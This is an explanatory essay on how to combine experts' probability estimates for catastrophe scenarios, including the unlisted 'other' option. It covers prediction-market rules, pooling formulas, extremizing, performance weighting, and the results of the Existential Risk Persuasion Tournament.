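On Polymarket, the holder of "other" loses ten units to the person who bet against it. Traders who know the rules will allow for this beforehand. If they think an unlisted candidate has a 40% chance of winning, and there is a 75% chance that such a winner would be named before the market closes, a share in "other" is worth 0.10 to them. The price is then an estimate of the chance that the winner will still be unnamed at the close, not the total probability of everything missing from today's list.

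Manifold's program uses a formula to set a new answer's starting price, which pushes the total above 100%. It then bets all the answers down until they add to 100% again. A and B can therefore fall for a while without any news about them, even though the bets themselves account for the new answer being split from "Other". The program also cancels standing orders on "Other", which were priced when it covered more.

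Metaculus scores forecasters on the probabilities they state and takes no bets, so a change in the list affects their scores rather than their money. Its FAQ has no specific rule for adding an option to an open question. Under its policy on edits, administrators mainly consider fairness to the forecasters and are most willing to clarify a question that hasn't been open for long. If an outcome occurs that the question's instructions don't cover, Metaculus may annul the question, and then nobody gets a score.

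Metaculus said it introduced multiple-choice questions so that forecasts on mutually exclusive outcomes would add to 100%. In its older question groups, each option is a separate question, and the medians don't have to add to 100%. Adding D to such a group would not lower the probabilities of A, B or "other", so the total could rise to 110%.

On a multiple-choice question, the score depends only on the probability given to the option that turns out to be right. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a baseline score that is 0 for someone who gives every option an equal share and 100 for a perfect forecast. For N options and a probability p on the right one, this means

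score = 100 × log(N × p) / log(N).

The expert's scores for forecasts that stand throughout would be:

| What happens | List of three | List of four, carve-out | List of four, proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +13 | +6 |
| D | +17 (as "other") | −66 | −66 |
| Something still unlisted | +17 | +13 | +26 |

If A happens, her 30% scores −10 on the short list and +13 on the long one, because the equal share she has to beat drops from 33% to 25%. If D happens, she scores 83 points lower on the longer list, whereas a forecaster who had meant D by "other" could score +34 by moving her whole 40% to the new option, but only if she updated her forecast in time. Metaculus reports other scores too, but baseline scores from lists of different lengths shouldn't be compared directly.

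When anyone can add options, some may overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a Manifold market on why OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman. Users added answers that duplicated or nearly duplicated others, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", and for a time the market was uninformative. Even after it improved, most of the top answers were versions of the same explanation, so that explanation's probability was split among them. In a survey, an editor who checks each suggestion against the existing entries would prevent this.

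### Repeating a survey with a longer list

Suppose a survey team repeats its survey after two years with D added to the list. The experts give D 10%, and "other" falls from 40% to 30%. "Other" now covers less, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the experts are less worried about unlisted dangers. The team can compare the two surveys by adding D's share to the new "other", which gives 40% again. This works for any new entry that doesn't overlap with A or B. The team can't split the old "other" to match the new list, because the experts never said how much of it was for D.

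The team should therefore publish both years' results on the shorter list, and give D separately for the second year. It should also keep each expert's answers, since adding the group medians wouldn't give the median of the merged answers. The old answers of experts who don't return for the second round still fit the shorter list, so nobody has to guess what they would have said about D.

A second survey is harder to interpret if it gives A and B 27% each, D 10% and "other" 36%, so that D and "other" together come to 46%. Perhaps the experts hadn't counted D in the old "other", or they may have learned something that made A and B less likely. The longer list may also have raised the figure, since people can give a higher total when "other" is unpacked or an option is added. Giving a random half of the experts the old list again would help tell this effect from a real change of mind. If that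 half still gives "other" 40%, the extra six points come from the list, and if it gives 46%, the experts' views have changed.

That comparison can't show what individual experts meant by "other" the first time. The easiest way to find out is to ask them in the first survey to list what "other" includes, with rough shares. An expert who wrote "asteroids 15, climate 15, things nobody has thought of 10" has made it fairly clear where the probability for a new scenario should come from. If nobody had thought of D, its probability should come from the last ten points, and giving D 10% would use them all. She would then have to say whether she now believes that nothing else is missing.

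## Combining the experts' answers

Most surveys report one figure per option for the whole panel, so someone has to choose a formula for combining the experts' answers. That choice can change the share for "other" as much as changing the list can.

### Three rules on one table

The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If the weights w₁ to wₙ add to 1, then for any option A,

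pooled P(A) = w₁ × P₁(A) + w₂ × P₂(A) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(A).

This rule goes back to work by Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace, according to Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds. It raises each expert's probability to the power of her weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that the options add to 100%:

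pooled P(A) = P₁(A)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(A)^wₙ / (the sum of these products over all options).

The option-by-option median takes the middle answer for each option separately. Here are the three rules applied to three experts with equal weights, who each divide 100% among scenarios A, B and C and "other":

| | A | B | C | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
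| Expert 2 | 10% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Linear pool | 26.7% | 30% | 10% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Logarithmic pool | 24.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 32.1% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

For A, the logarithmic pool takes the cube root of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.182. The four cube roots add to 0.752, so A's pooled probability is 0.182 / 0.752, or 24.2%.

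All three experts give C 10%, yet the logarithmic pool gives it 13.3%. A geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average when the numbers differ, and the gap grows as they move apart. The experts disagree about A, B and "other", so those options lose probability, and rescaling gives some of it to C. The logarithmic pool therefore favours scenarios that experts agree on, whether or not the experts have good evidence.

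### Medians that do not add up

Survey reports often use medians because one extreme answer can't move them far. Expert 3 could raise "other" from 70% to 95% and the median for "other" would still be 20%. But the medians in the table come from different experts, and they add up to only 60%.

The medians of the twelve answers add up to only 60%, including 20% for "other". An analyst who wants them to total 100% can rescale all four, which raises "other" to 33.3%, or keep the medians for A, B and C and give "other" the remainder, which is 60%.

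The medians in the 2021 survey of AI scenarios, including 20% for "other", add to between 70% and 82.5%. Rescaling them to add to 100% would raise "other" to between 24% and 29%, while giving "other" whatever the listed scenarios leave would raise it to between 37.5% and 50%. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems are out of control, but the separate medians for those three add to at most 37.5%, or at most 48% after rescaling.

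The table shows how this can happen. The experts' totals for "A or B" are 80%, 70% and 20%, with a median of 70%, but the separate medians for A and B add to only 30%. Expert 1 puts most of her probability on A and expert 2 puts most of his on B, so taking the median of each option discards both high answers. If the analyst merges A and B first, the medians are 70%, 10% and 20%, which add to 100%, and "other" stays at 20%. Anyone who reports medians should therefore calculate the median of each total from the individual answers and say whether she has rescaled anything.

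The linear pool doesn't have this problem. As long as every expert answers for every option, the averages add up to 100%, just as each expert's answers do, so "other" comes to 33.3% whether the analyst averages it directly or subtracts the rest from 100%. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014), Dietrich and List study a similar procedure, in which a group first pools its probabilities for "basic" events and then uses these to constrain the "derivative" ones. They show that this leads to linear pooling under a variety of assumptions. "Other" could naturally be treated as a derivative event, because its meaning depends on which scenarios are listed.

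### How a zero or a merger changes "other"

If expert 1 believes the list is complete and moves her 10% from "other" to A, the linear pool for "other" falls from 33.3% to 30% and the median stays at 20%. The logarithmic pool falls to zero despite expert 3's 70%, because any product that includes a zero is zero.

If one expert gives an option 0%, its logarithmic pool is 0%, however large the panel. For example, in a survey with only two options, "on the list" and "other", if 74 of 75 experts give "other" 20% and one gives it 0%, the pooled probability of "other" is 0%. If that one expert had written 0.1%, it would have been 18.8%.

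Experts give zeros often enough to matter. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some participants put the probability of human extinction from AI at exactly 0%, perhaps only because they rounded down. Analysts can replace a zero with a small number, but in a small panel the result depends heavily on which number they choose. Replacing expert 1's zero with 1%, and lowering A to match, gives a logarithmic pool of 17.7% for "other", while replacing it with 0.1% gives 9.1%.

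Dietrich and List limit the logarithmic pool to experts who give every possibility more than zero. Otherwise, each option might get a zero from somebody, which would leave nothing to rescale. A designer using this pool should ask for a non-zero answer on the form, and ask anyone who still writes 0% whether she means that nothing unlisted could happen.

The logarithmic pool also depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. If the analyst merges A and B before pooling, the experts' probabilities for "A or B" are 80%, 70% and 20%, and those for C and "other" stay the same. But the pooled probability of "other" falls from 32.1% to 29.3%, while the linear pool gives "other" 33.3% both times. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* has a smaller example, in which two forecasters agree that there is a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light.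 The logarithmic pool for "no rain" is 52% if the list separates heavy from light rain, and 50% if it doesn't.

This effect comes only from the arithmetic, with the experts' beliefs and answers held fixed, whereas the pull towards equal shares changes what experts write down. Someone who wanted a lower figure for "other" could get one by merging two scenarios. Dietrich and List call this agenda manipulation, and count the linear pool's immunity to it as a practical advantage.

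### What no rule can do at once

Mathematicians have studied pooling by writing down properties that a good rule should have and proving which rules have them. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, only linear pools have both of the following:

- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
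- If the experts agree on everything, the pool agrees with them.

A third desirable property, called external Bayesianity, is that it shouldn't matter whether experts learn something before or after the analyst pools their answers. Logarithmic pools have it, but Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool can't guarantee it unless one expert has all the weight. So no rule has all three properties without giving one expert all the weight.

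The conflict arises as soon as a survey reports shares "assuming that the cause is on this list". Under that assumption, "other" drops out and the remaining probabilities grow to fill 100%. The analyst can do this to the pooled figures, or to each expert's answers before she pools them:

| Assuming that the cause is on the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool first, then drop "other" | 40% | 45% | 15% |
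| Drop "other" first, then linear pool | 37.5% | 43.5% | 19.0% |
| Logarithmic pool, in either order | 35.6% | 44.8% | 19.6% |

The linear results differ because pooling first changes the experts' weights. A theorem by Raiffa (1968) implies that each expert's weight becomes proportional to the probability she gave to the assumption that the cause is on the list. The three experts gave it 90%, 80% and 30%, so their weights change from a third each to 45%, 40% and 15%.

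Elkin and Pettigrew defend this kind of shift with an example. One person thinks a horse probably won yesterday's race, another thinks it probably lost, and they then read in the newspaper that it won. It seems reasonable to trust the first person more about today's race. But in the survey, the designer has only assumed that the list contains the cause, so expert 3 has not lost credibility. If readers want to know how the panel compares the listed scenarios, the analyst should drop "other" from each expert's answers before averaging them.

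Pooling can also lose the experts' agreement that two risks are independent. Suppose two experts both consider a great war and a pandemic independent. The first gives each event a probability of 10%, and so gives both together 1%. The second gives each event 50%, and both together 25%. Averaging gives 30% for each event and 13% for both, but independent events with those probabilities would happen together only 9% of the time. The pooled figures therefore imply a connection that neither expert believes in. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a serious fault, because a group that bets on such figures can be certain to lose money. Dietrich and List are less worried, since some judgements of independence are accidental and don't reflect any insight into causes. No linear or logarithmic pool avoids the problem in general unless it follows a single expert. A survey that needs the probability of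 two catastrophes together should therefore ask for it.

### The case for averaging

Linear pools have an advantage when somebody has to act on the result. Suppose a measure costs 12 units and saves 100 if C turns out to be the cause. Each of the three experts gives C 10%, so each expects the measure to save 10 units and would reject it. The logarithmic pool gives C 13.3%, which raises the expected saving to 13.3 units and makes the measure look worthwhile. Elkin and Pettigrew prove a theorem of Mongin's that any rule other than a linear pool will sometimes recommend what every expert rejects, even if the experts all have the same values. If their values differ too, no rule can prevent this.

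There is also an argument from accuracy. If the usual squared error measures how far an estimate is from the truth, then

error of the average = average error of the experts − average squared distance of the experts from their average.

Suppose the cause turns out to be something unlisted. The experts' squared errors on "other" are then 0.81, 0.64 and 0.09, which average 0.513. The linear pool's answer of 33.3% has a squared error of 0.444, which equals that average minus 0.069, the average squared distance of the experts' answers from the pool's. Because this distance can't be negative, the linear pool always does at least as well as an expert picked at random would do on average. It can still do much worse than the best expert, here expert 3, whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

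The logarithmic pool is better than averaging at handling a common defect, answers that don't add to 100%. Suppose one expert gives "other" 10% and her answers add to 100%, while another gives it 80% and his add to 200%. If the analyst rescales the second expert's answers and then averages, "other" gets 25%. Averaging first and then rescaling gives it 30%, because the second expert's larger numbers count for more. With the logarithmic pool the order makes no difference, since any factor that multiplies all of one expert's answers cancels out. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that this might be a reason to prefer it. A designer can avoid the problem more simply with a form that doesn't accept answers until they add to 100%.

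### Log-odds and pushing towards the extremes

Many forecasters average log-odds instead of probabilities. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. For a question with only two outcomes, averaging log-odds gives the same result as the logarithmic pool.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give very different results when the probabilities are small. If three experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, the average probability is 3.4%, nearly all of it due to the third expert. Averaging their log-odds gives 0.22%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to distrust the higher figure. Random errors push the average probability towards 50%, because an expert whose considered view is 1% can err by at most one percentage point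 downwards but by many upwards. This doesn't happen to the median or, arguably, to the average of log-odds.

The argument depends on the high answer being an error. If the third expert knows something the other two don't, averaging log-odds hides a warning. The method also needs care on a list, because applying it to each option in the table separately gives A 20.9%, B 25.7%, C 10% and "other" 28.7%, which add to only 85%.

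Baron and colleagues recommend moving an average closer to 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives a probability of two thirds that tomorrow's flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled answer is two thirds. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads in two flips between them, and the right answer is three quarters. Averaging gives two thirds in both cases because it doesn't account for whether the experts had separate evidence.

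When the experts' information is entirely private, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying their probabilities without taking a root, and then rescaling. If we assume that the experts would have started from equal shares, the answers in the table give A 18.2%, B 36.4%, C 3.0% and "other" 42.4%. C is this low because three experts separately concluded that it was unlikely. The logarithmic pool raised C to 13.3% on the same answers. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the experts were relying on the same evidence.

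*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* discusses a common formula that raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. Choosing d is difficult. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that a 2014 study of forecasts with known outcomes put the best value between 1.161 and 3.921. If the pooled probability of "other" is 28.7%, the lower value of d reduces it to 25.8% and the higher one to 2.7%.

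Even the direction of the correction is uncertain. The formula moves probabilities away from 50%, but *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) moves the average away from what people would have expected before seeing specific evidence. If that starting point for "other" was 10%, the experts' evidence has raised it to 28.7%, and a correction for separate evidence should raise it further. With a d of 1.5, moving away from 50% lowers "other" to 20%, while moving away from 10% raises it to 43%.

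*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that extremizing by the right amount does substantially better than averaging when the analyst knows the starting point. It also describes two situations that the analyst can't tell apart, though she should extremize a lot in one and not at all in the other. Forecasting platforms can use the outcomes of past questions to work out how much to extremize, but catastrophe surveys have no such outcomes.

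*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* advises extremizing little when experts work closely together and a lot when their sources differ widely. Specialists in AI risk mostly read the same papers and discuss the same scenarios, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. A panel of virologists, nuclear strategists and AI researchers has more, but each group's private knowledge concerns a different entry on the list, and none has special evidence about "other". It therefore seems safer not to extremize the average probability for "other".

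### Experts who divide events differently

All these rules assume that the experts judged the same options. Suppose that 30 of expert 3's 70 points for "other" belong to a scenario that the other two experts counted under A. Moving those points to A makes his answers 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. In the linear pool, "other" drops from 33.3% to 23.3% and A rises from 26.7% to 36.7%, though no expert has changed their mind. An analyst can make this correction only if expert 3 has said what his "other" contains. The unclear condition in the 2021 survey could have had a similar effect.

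One response is to make every expert use the same list with strict definitions. Bordley (2009), in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, warns that this can make the answers less informative, because experts often think about the same problem in different ways. A nuclear strategist may divide wars by how they start, and a climate scientist by how much soot they produce. Bordley proposes a method that lets experts keep their own divisions and uses their probabilities to update a client's beliefs. This suits an official who wants to improve her own estimates. But a published survey has many readers with different beliefs, so its designer would have to choose one set of starting beliefs or report several results.

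The linear pool can handle simple cases. If expert 2 had given a single probability of 70% for "A or B", the analyst could still average the three experts' figures for "A or B", C and "other". For A alone, she could only give a range for the average, from 23.3% to 46.7%, because expert 2's probability for A could be anything from 0% to 70%. To use the logarithmic pool, she would have to merge A and B for all three experts, which would lower the pooled probability of "other" to 29.3%.

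Missing answers cause similar difficulties. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* extends linear averaging to let experts skip events they don't feel able to judge, and reports that the method did well on real forecasting data. But the results of such methods can depend on whether an expert writes down a probability that her other answers already imply. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two climate scientists and three possible rises in sea level. The first scientist gives 10% to a rise below 1 cm and 30% to a rise of 1–2 cm. The second gives 50% to a rise of 1–2 cm and 40% to a rise above 2 cm. A method that looks for the coherent probabilities closest to these four numbers gives the largest rise 44%. If the first scientist also writes down the implied 60% for the largest rise, and the second writes down the implied 10% for the smallest, the same method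 gives the largest rise 50%.

Pettigrew completes each expert's answers before pooling them. Where the answers don't determine the missing figures, he fills them in by assuming as little as possible, which for a simple list means dividing the remaining probability equally. An expert who gave A 40% and left the rest of our list blank would get 20% for "other", but only 10% if the list had seven options. The length of the list would again decide the share for "other", this time through the analyst's assumption. When an expert leaves "other" blank, it is better to ask her again or to report how many experts left it blank.

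### A different panel for each item

Dietrich and List point out that giving experts different weights for different events can produce figures that break the rules of probability. Letting each expert judge only the scenarios she knows best carries this risk. In an extreme case, the analyst might take A from expert 1, B from expert 2, "other" from expert 3 and C from all of them, and get 60% for A, 60% for B, 70% for "other" and 10% for C, a total of 200%. Rescaling to 100% would give "other" 35%, mainly because its specialist thought it likely, as the specialists for A and B thought theirs were.

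In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, experts judged only the risks they knew about, so each risk had its own panel. This does no harm within a single risk, because the same people divided 100 points among all five levels of severity. The average points for each level, which MIT FutureTech shows in an online chart, therefore add up to 100.

Comparisons between risks are less reliable when not every expert judges every risk. The average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Part of that gap may arise because people who study dangerous capabilities are more worried about AI in general. An analyst could check this by comparing only the answers of experts who judged both risks. To estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, the analyst would also need to know whether the people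 who expect one catastrophe expect another, which the separate averages can't show.

### Why the spread belongs beside the pooled figure

None of the three experts in the table gave "other" a probability near the average of 33.3%. A panel that answered 32%, 33% and 35% would have the same average, and a planner could treat a third as that panel's common view. For the panel in the table, she should ask expert 3 what he has in mind, because his 70% accounts for most of the average and may rest on a scenario that belongs on the list.

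Confidence intervals don't show how much the experts disagree. The Delphi study reports an average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the average is estimated, and it would narrow with more experts even if they disagreed just as much. If that panel had about 100 members, an interval this wide would imply a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points in their answers. The study's team also warns that its averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

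Elkin and Pettigrew discuss rules that pool opinions into a range. The simplest would report 10% to 70% for "other". Such a range never overstates agreement, and it has some properties that single figures lack. But the two most extreme experts set it, and adding experts can widen it but never narrow it. In the 2022 tournament, the highest probability that a superforecaster gave for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. The range of the middle half of the answers is more useful. In the 2021 survey, it was 15 to 31 percentage points wide, depending on the option.

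Those limits are given separately for each option, so readers can't tell from them whether the experts who favour A are the ones who dismiss "other". The best supplement to a pooled figure is therefore the full set of answers, with one anonymous row for each expert. Readers can then merge options, use a different pooling rule, or leave out everyone who wrote 0%, and see how much the share for "other" changes.

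## Weighting experts whose forecasts cannot be scored

Analysts usually weight experts equally when they don't know which ones to trust. An analyst who wants to improve on equal weights can't check forecasts of catastrophes against outcomes, so she has to rely on substitutes, such as the experts' own confidence, their accuracy on questions with known answers, or their skill at predicting one another's answers.

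### Confidence as a weight

The easiest method is to ask the experts how confident they are and use their ratings as weights. Suppose the three experts who gave "other" 10%, 20% and 70% rate their confidence at 4, 3 and 1, on the 0-to-6 scale that Clarke and colleagues used in 2021. The weighted average for "other" is (4 × 10% + 3 × 20% + 1 × 70%) / 8, or 21.3%, compared with 33.3% under equal weights.

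Confidence weights will probably lower the reserve in real surveys too. An expert who gives "other" 70% thinks the list has missed most of what matters, and so has good reason to report low confidence. The weights then discount the experts who most doubt the list. The weights also depend on how the designer numbers the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same three ratings would be 5, 4 and 2, and "other" would get 24.5%.

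Confidence is a doubtful guide to accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reprint the scores of nine experts who estimated the damage invasive species do to the Great Lakes of North America. The expert with the most precise ranges was the least accurate on test questions, and the expert with the least precise ranges was the most accurate. Giving a precise range isn't the same as rating oneself highly, and narrow ranges miss the truth more easily, but people who sound sure clearly don't always know more. Colleagues' opinions are no better a guide, since a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke cite found that experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publications, but not performance.

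The median confidence rating in the 2021 survey was only 2. Weighting experts by confidence can't show that the whole panel is unsure, because the weights only compare the experts with one another. A panel in which everyone answers 2 gets the same pooled figures as one in which everyone answers 6. An analyst could instead print the ratings beside the results and report how much the average changes if she leaves out everyone who chose 0 or 1. This would be better than moving an unsure panel's answers towards an equal split, which would add to the pull towards equal shares that the list already creates.

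### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, from 1988, weights experts by their performance on a test. The test questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows or will soon know the answers, but the experts don't. For each test question and each question of interest, the experts give values that they are 5%, 50% and 95% sure the true value will not exceed.

The analyst first scores each expert's statistical accuracy. The range between an expert's 5% and 95% values should contain the truth nine times out of ten, so on ten test questions about one true value should fall outside. The score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would do at least as badly by chance. It is 0.07 if three true values fall outside, 0.01 if four do, and 0.002 if five do. The score also depends on the medians. If all ten true values were above an expert's medians,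 her ranges might be wide enough, but an accurate expert would get this result only once in 1,024 tests.

An expert could pass the accuracy test by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score that rewards narrower ones. The analyst multiplies the accuracy score by the information score. Within a study, information usually varies about threefold between experts, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by being precise. Experts below an accuracy cutoff get a weight of zero. The analyst weights the rest in proportion to their combined scores and combines their answers in a linear pool.

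Before the official figures came out, the nine experts in the Great Lakes study answered 13 test questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006. Their accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. Seven experts got no weight, and the other two got 35% and 65%. The weighted combination of those two scored 0.93, while an equally weighted average of all nine scored 0.044. The two methods gave similar medians for the damage, but the ranges from equal weighting were 34% wider on average.

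Weights like these could greatly change the figure for "other". If expert 3 failed the test and experts 1 and 2 got 35% and 65% of the weight, the pooled share would fall from 33.3% to 16.5%. The scenario behind expert 3's 70% would no longer affect the result because of his answers to unrelated questions.

### The record and the dispute

Colson and Cooke review 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and 2015. Only 87 experts scored above 0.05 for accuracy and 233 scored below, although all were established in their fields. Performance weights gave a more accurate combination than equal weights in 26 of the studies, and a better combined score for accuracy and information in 31.

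These comparisons are biased towards performance weights, because the same test questions are used to set the weights and to judge the result. A fairer check uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a summary measure that Colson and Cooke devised for this check.

Researchers disagree about how to split the questions. Some removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Cooke objected that this penalises performance weights unfairly. If an expert gets one question badly wrong, removing it raises her weight, and the analyst then tests that higher weight on the question she got wrong. With other splits, having few questions to set the weights makes it hard to tell good experts from bad ones, and having few left for the test makes it hard to tell the two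 methods apart. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several such attempts by other researchers. Because Cooke invented the model and co-wrote the favourable review, a similar count by the model's critics would be stronger evidence.

These checks also don't use the questions the studies were meant to answer. Outcomes for those questions are known in none of the 33 studies and in only two of 45 earlier ones. Performance weighting can also exclude most of a panel. In 13 of the 33 studies, the usual version of the model gave all the weight to one expert, often because adding a second would not have improved the score. If this happened in a catastrophe survey, the published reserve would be one person's opinion.

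### Are there test questions for catastrophes?

Test questions have to resemble the questions of interest. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than anyone else and their scores don't predict how they do in their own field. A survey on AI could ask about next year's benchmark results, and one on pandemics could ask about unpublished counts of laboratory infections. Such questions test knowledge that bears on the named scenarios, but it's hard to think of one that tests judgement about dangers missing from the list.

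Colson and Cooke also say that expert judgement is best suited to things that are measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans, which experts can estimate from its effects in other animals. Judgement is unsuitable where a field has no relevant expertise or related measurements, and their example is the behaviour of a god. A natural pandemic is more like the poison, because experts have related evidence to draw on, but they have worryingly little for the part of "other" that nobody has thought of.

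Experts are also hard to test on low probabilities. Suppose the test consists of ten unrelated events, and an expert gives each a probability of 1%. The chance that none of them happens is 90% if she is right, and still 60% if the true probability of each is 5%. An expert who is wrong by a factor of five would therefore usually get the same result as one who is exactly right, and only a test with hundreds of such events could reliably tell them apart.

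### What discussion changes

A survey team can let the experts learn from one another instead of weighting them differently. A Delphi study does this through anonymous written summaries. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the experts first answer privately, then compare figures and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question with a facilitator. They then answer privately again, and the analyst averages the second answers. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which O'Hagan helped to develop, also begins with private answers and a discussion, but the group then agrees on a single set of probabilities. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everything, so nobody has to abandon their own opinion.

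If the experts agree more afterwards, that doesn't show that the panel has become more accurate. Suppose again that the cause turns out to be unlisted, so that the three experts' squared errors on "other" average 0.513 and their pool's is 0.444. If they all move to 33.3%, their average error falls to 0.444 but the pool's doesn't change. If the two with low figures win the argument and everyone settles on 15%, both errors rise to 0.72. The same agreement on 15% would have lowered both errors if the cause had been on the list.

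To find out whether discussion helps, researchers have to compare the pooled answers from before and after it on questions with known outcomes. Colson and Cooke warn that methods based on group interaction can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics. Anonymity helps reduce deference to senior colleagues, but an expert who is alone in seeing a danger may still give way to the majority.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

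Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters to see whether people who disagreed about catastrophic risks could persuade one another. Participants answered up to 172 forecasting questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and other subjects. Some questions were due to resolve within two years, and others not until 2100.

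The tournament had four stages. Participants first worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The institute next merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team could read the reasoning of another team that had worked on the same questions. Because forecasts on the long-run questions could not be scored against outcomes, bonuses went to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

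These are the groups' median probabilities at the end, including some that readers quoted from the full report:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

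The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, says the groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and most similar on nuclear war. For extinction, that contrast does not hold when the forecasts are compared as ratios, because the experts' median was between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both risks.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. People strongly concerned about AI also overestimated others' long-run forecasts of AI risk. People who think their view is widely shared have less reason to look for what they have missed.

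The tournament's format may have contributed to the continued disagreement. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled mostly anonymous teammates, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten his own reasoning. Another thought comment threads were unsuited to such complex topics and had wanted calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that slow written debate doesn't settle disagreements about extinction, but weaker evidence about what a facilitated meeting would do.

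A shared list of things to watch for might not settle disagreements between experts. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The questions whose answers would change one side's mind were largely different from those that would change the other's.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

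By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
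| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. An analyst might want to give the experts more weight as a result, but how much more depends on how she counts the evidence. If the four outcomes were independent, she could multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities, which would give the experts about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in AI systems, so together they may provide little more evidence than one outcome would. The ratio between the groups' average probabilities for the four outcomes is only 2.5. Averaging the groups' medians for extinction caused by AI gives 1.7% with equal weights, 2.3% with a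 weight of 2.5 to 1, and nearly 3% with 65 to 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend.

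People's accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting by accuracy would do little to change the pooled estimates. Some estimates may still be better than others. According to the tournament report, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 short-run indicators, so the outcomes could hardly show which group was right about extinction. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

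Combining the forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Some of the tournament's bonuses used reciprocal scoring, a method for scoring forecasts that nobody can check against outcomes. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters get their scores in days, even if the question concerns 2100.

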